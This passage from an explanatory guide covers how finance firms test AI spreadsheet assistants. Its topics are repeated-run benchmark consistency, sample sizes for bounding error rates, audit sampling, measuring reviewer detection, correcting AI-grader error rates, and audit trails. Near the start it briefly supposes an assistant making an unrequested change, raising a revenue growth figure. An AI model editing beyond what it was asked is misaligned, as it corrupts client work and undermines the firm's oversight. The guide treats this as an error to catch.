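The last column is the one to compare with the firm's error tolerance, provided the column's severity labels match what the firm considers material. The share of correct decisions helps the firm find what the assistant does badly. The weighted score is unsafe to use as a pass mark because Lau and colleagues found that work scoring above 95 can still be unfit to send to a client.

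The scoring also has to cover changes that nobody requested. If the assistant raises revenue growth from 4% to 5%, none of the 20 expected decisions is wrong, so the firm should list the change as an extra error and rate its severity.

### Success in one run and success in every run

An assistant may get a task right once and wrong the next time. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, introduced a test that measures this in *Announcing AA-AnalystAgent* (2026). It gave 26 models 80 questions about real spreadsheets and documents, and each model attempted every question five times.

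| Model, August 2026 | Average for a single run | Right in all five runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 64% | 41% |

GPT-5.5 did best on a single run, but Claude Opus 5 was more consistent. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview matched Opus 5 on a single run but fell 13 points behind when all five runs had to be correct. Gemini answered 81% of the 80 questions correctly at least once. It got about 33 right on every run, 32 on only some runs, and 15 on none. A firm that tested each task once could not tell which tasks would have inconsistent results.

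The scores have improved since. In early December, Artificial Analysis' *AA-AnalystAgent Benchmark* listed GPT-6.2 Astra first, with 62.5% of the 80 questions right in all five runs. Even this model, the most consistent, got at least one run wrong on the other 30 questions. A different model had the best average for a single run, at 71.3%. The test asks for answers rather than edits to a workbook, so these percentages won't carry over to a debt schedule, but a firm still needs repeated runs to measure accuracy there.

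Published tests still rarely run each task more than once. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists agent tests that run each task once and another that runs each task three times.

Five correct runs don't prove that a task is safe. If the assistant failed a task 45% of the time, it would still have a 5% chance of passing five runs in a row. Repeating tasks is a good way to find those the assistant does unreliably, but the firm needs to test many different tasks to estimate how often the assistant will fail in practice.

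### How many edits the firm has to check

Suppose a fraction r of edits contain a material error. The chance that n independent edits are all clean is (1 − r)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below r, the firm needs enough clean edits to bring that chance down to 5%:

n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − r).

| Error rate to rule out | Clean edits needed | Needed if the reviewer catches 60% of faulty edits |
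|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 99 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,992 |

The middle column applies only if the check catches every error. A check against a reference workbook may come close to this, but a reviewer of live edits will miss some errors. The last column therefore replaces r with 0.6r, the share of edits in which the reviewer would find an error.

A team that makes ten important edits a week would need six weeks to collect 59 of them, 30 weeks to collect 299 and almost six years to collect 2,995. At that pace, a firm cannot demonstrate a 0.1% error rate this way if the assistant changes every few months. It would need other evidence, such as a separate recalculation of every key figure.

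The edits also have to be independent. Five runs on each of 60 tasks do not give 300 independent edits, because an assistant that gets a task wrong once will probably get it wrong again. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which examines AI reviews of scientific papers, deals with a similar problem by resampling whole papers instead of single comments when it calculates its margins of error. A firm can resample whole workbooks in the same way. If all 299 edits come from one template, the result applies only to that template.

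A rule that allows no errors will also reject many good assistants. One with a true error rate of 1% has only a 55% chance of getting through 59 edits without a mistake. If the assistant makes a mistake, the firm has to count it and check more edits. It cannot discard the sample and keep drawing new ones until one has no errors. The table below gives the highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence. The figures come from McGraw Hill's *Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance*, which reproduces a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants.

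| Edits checked | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 2.4% | 3.8% | 5.0% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 2.4% | 3.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.3% |

One error in 300 edits therefore doesn't show that the assistant is unfit, but the firm would have to extend the sample to about 500 edits and find no more errors before it could claim an error rate of about 1%.

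### What an auditor's 5% means

Auditors use the same arithmetic to test whether staff follow a control. Under *AS 2315*, the PCAOB's standard on audit sampling, the auditor sets a *tolerable rate*, the highest rate of departures from the control that would not change how much the auditor plans to rely on that control. An auditor who relies heavily on the sample might choose 5% or less, and one with other evidence might accept 10% or more.

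In the standard's example, the tolerable rate is 5% and the auditor tests 60 items. If the auditor finds no departures, they may accept the remaining risk, which is consistent with the formula's sample size of 59. Two or more departures may make the risk too high. The example doesn't cover a single departure, but in that case the true rate could be as high as about 7.7%, so the auditor would probably want more evidence.

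If the control requires an independent review before release, an edit that skips the review is a departure even if every cell is right. If 5% of edits skip the review and one in ten of those contains a material error, then 0.5% of all edits are released unreviewed with a material error. Reviewers can also miss errors in edits whose reviews are properly documented. A firm that shows the auditor 60 signed reviews therefore has evidence that those reviews took place, but it hasn't shown that 95% of its edits are correct.

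An auditor can use one sample for both tests by checking whether each edit was reviewed and whether it contains errors. Under AS 2315, the sample should be the larger of the two sizes the tests would need separately. Showing that fewer than 5% of edits were not reviewed takes about 60 edits, but showing that fewer than 1% are wrong takes 299, so the combined sample would need 299.

How the auditor draws the sample matters as much as its size. Every edit must have a chance of selection, and the sample should ideally cover the whole period under audit. The PCAOB points out that sampling recorded items cannot reveal omitted ones. Similarly, a sample from a firm's review log will miss edits that skipped review, so the firm should start from a list of all workbooks that changed during the year. If the review notes for a selected edit are missing, and no other test can replace them, the auditor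 should ordinarily count that edit as a departure.

### Measuring the reviewers

An error rate measured on live edits includes only the errors that reviewers catch. A firm can measure their detection rate by planting known errors in test copies and counting how many the reviewers find. The copies should go through the normal review with the usual deadline, and the firm has to keep them separate from the live files. Staff should know that the firm runs such tests, but not which files it uses.

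A firm could use the method Poeltl and colleagues used to test their AI judge. For each criterion, they prepared one workbook that met it and another with a clear but not obvious fault. The clean copy is needed because a reviewer who marks everything as suspicious will find every planted error. In the acquisition model, one copy could take interest from the correct column and the other from the column to its left.

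A test with few planted errors gives only a rough estimate of a reviewer's detection rate. If a reviewer finds 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated rate is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. With 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%. The firm could reach 100 by combining several reviewers' results, but this would give a team average, not a score for each person. The mix of planted errors should resemble the mistakes the assistant makes, since typing slips are easier to find than a misread loan agreement.

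Planted errors may still be easier to find than real ones. The firm can estimate how many real errors remain by having two people review the same workbook separately. Suppose one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The first reviewer found six of the second's 10 errors, which suggests a detection rate of 60%. If 12 errors are 60% of the total, there are 20 in all:

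12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20.

One reviewer found 12 errors and the other found 10, including 6 that both found. Together they found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors. The estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20, so about four remain unfound. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

The calculation assumes that the reviewers work independently and that no error is much easier to find than another. When these assumptions fail, the estimate is usually too low, because reviewers tend to notice the same obvious errors and miss the same subtle ones, which increases the overlap. For example, if the workbook contains five more errors that neither reviewer could spot without the loan agreement, the estimate is still 20 but the true total is 25, and nine errors remain instead of four.

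Small changes in the overlap also change the estimate considerably. With five errors in common, the estimate would be 24 errors, seven of them unfound, while with seven in common it would be about 17, two of them unfound. False alarms distort the estimate too, so someone should confirm each suspected error before it is calculated. A firm can treat a high estimate as a reason to keep checking, but should not treat a low one as proof that the workbook is free of errors.

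### How far to trust an AI grader

Checking hundreds of edits by hand is expensive, so firms will be tempted to let an AI grade them. Lau and colleagues' AI grader cost about 50 cents per task and agreed with bankers on 88.2% of 1,356 criteria. Two bankers graded each criterion separately, agreeing on only 84.6%, and a third settled their disagreements.

The grader agreed with the settled answers more often than one banker (85.8%) but less often than another (90.9%). It wrongly failed about 7% of the criteria that the work had met and wrongly passed 18.6% of those that the work had not met, so a firm that used it to approve edits would let through nearly one fault in five.

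The MBABench-2.0 judge had a miss rate of 11.1% and a false-alarm rate of 1.82% on agents' real work, compared with 3.4% and 0.31% on hand-made examples with planted errors. It was about three times as likely to miss a fault in real work as a planted one, so a firm should test its own grader on finished edits that people have checked as well as on planted errors.

Once the firm knows how often its grader makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the overall result. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. For violations, it is:

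true rate = (observed rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate).

If the MBABench-2.0 judge flags 5% of criteria as violated, the corrected rate is (0.05 − 0.0182) ÷ (1 − 0.111 − 0.0182), or about 3.7%. Out of 1,000 criteria, about 37 would be real violations. The judge would catch 32 or 33 of these and add 17 or 18 false alarms, so about a third of its 50 flags would be wrong.

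The correction can raise the raw violation rate as well as lower it. When violations are rare, false alarms outnumber missed violations, so the raw rate is too high. With this judge, the two errors balance when about 14% of criteria are violated. Above that, the raw rate is too low, and an observed 30% implies a true rate of about 32%.

The corrected 3.7% is uncertain because the judge's error rates come from only 12 workbooks. If the firm had graded 1,000 criteria, Lee and colleagues' method would give a 95% range of about 2% to 6%. Criteria in the same workbook tend to fail together, so the real range is probably wider. The firm can narrow it by grading more edits and by having people check more of the judge's verdicts.

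Correcting a measured violation rate for the grader's own errors is unreliable when the grader is weak. If the BankerToolBench grader reported a violation rate of 5%, the correction would produce a negative number, because the grader's false-alarm rate is about 7%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such results to zero. That may be reasonable in research, but a firm should not tell an auditor on that basis that it has no errors. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable as a grader gets closer to guessing. With a miss rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 30%, a one-point change in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by more than three points.

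The correction adjusts an average but doesn't identify which reports are wrong, so a firm can't use it to clear an individual workbook for release. A 3.7% violation rate per criterion also doesn't mean that 3.7% of edits are faulty.

### Records an auditor can test

An auditor should be able to trace any past edit from the request to the approved workbook, using six records.

| Record | Contents for the acquisition edit | What the auditor can test |
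|---|---|---|
| Request | The analyst's prompt and the version of the loan agreement | Whether the assistant did only what the analyst asked |
| Model version | The product, AI model, settings and date | Whether the firm's test results apply to this edit |
| Change log | The old and new contents of all 240 cells, with times and accounts | Whether the reviewer saw every change |
| Reviewer | Name, role and time of the review | Whether the reviewer was independent and finished before release |
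| Findings | "Third-quarter interest is zero; the agreement implies $8 million" | Whether the review could catch a material error |
| Corrections | The new formula, who entered it and a fresh comparison of versions | Whether the repair worked and changed nothing else |

A review that finds nothing still needs a findings record. The record should list the clauses, figures and formulas that the reviewer checked so that someone else can repeat the work, because an auditor learns very little from "No issues". All six records should carry the same reference number. The firm should also store a digital fingerprint of the approved file, a code calculated from its contents, to show that nobody changed the workbook between approval and release.

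Current products supply only part of the evidence an auditor needs. Claude for Excel's built-in records are easy to alter or clear, so administrators need to export them. A firm that records only "Copilot" may not know which AI model made an edit. Reviewers also have to record their own findings, whichever product the firm uses.

Logging depends on the product, the subscription and the administrator's settings, so the firm should test it before relying on it. An analyst can have the assistant make a small edit in a dummy workbook, close Excel and ask the IT department the next day for the prompt, the model version and every changed cell. If any of these is missing, the firm has to capture it another way, for example by saving the workbook before and after each edit.

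### Retesting when the assistant changes

A firm's evidence applies only to the assistant it tested. A new AI model is the clearest reason to retest, but the pass rates in MBABench-2.0 showed that a change in the surrounding product can matter just as much. Settings had a smaller effect there. Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code averaged 90.1 points at the maximum reasoning level, 88.3 at high and 86.9 at low. The firm should also retest after changing its templates or the assistant's standing instructions.

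A firm should test the old and new versions of an assistant on the same tasks. Suppose the old version passes 80 of 100 and the new one passes 84. The new version could have passed ten tasks that the old one failed, and failed six that the old one passed. A split at least that uneven would occur about 45% of the time if the versions were equally good, so the higher score is weak evidence of improvement. The firm should pay more attention to the six new failures. If they all involve repayment dates, it should tighten its review of those edits even though the total score rose.

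A full retest for every update may be too slow, so the firm can run a set of 59 varied tasks first. If the update has introduced a fault that affects 5% of edits, this set gives the firm a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. The firm can keep using the old version until the results are in, if the maker still offers it. If not, the firm should return to the stricter review it used before the assistant had a track record.

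People should also recheck the AI grader by regrading a sample of the new version's edits before the firm reports another corrected rate. Reusing the old correction assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate on the new version's work, an assumption that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* makes explicit. The assumption may fail if the new version writes longer formulas or makes mistakes that are harder to spot.

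Makers may also update a product without changing its name. Running the same few tasks every week can reveal this, especially tasks the assistant has always got right. If the assistant starts to fail one, the firm should record the date, because the auditor will want to know which edits came after that.
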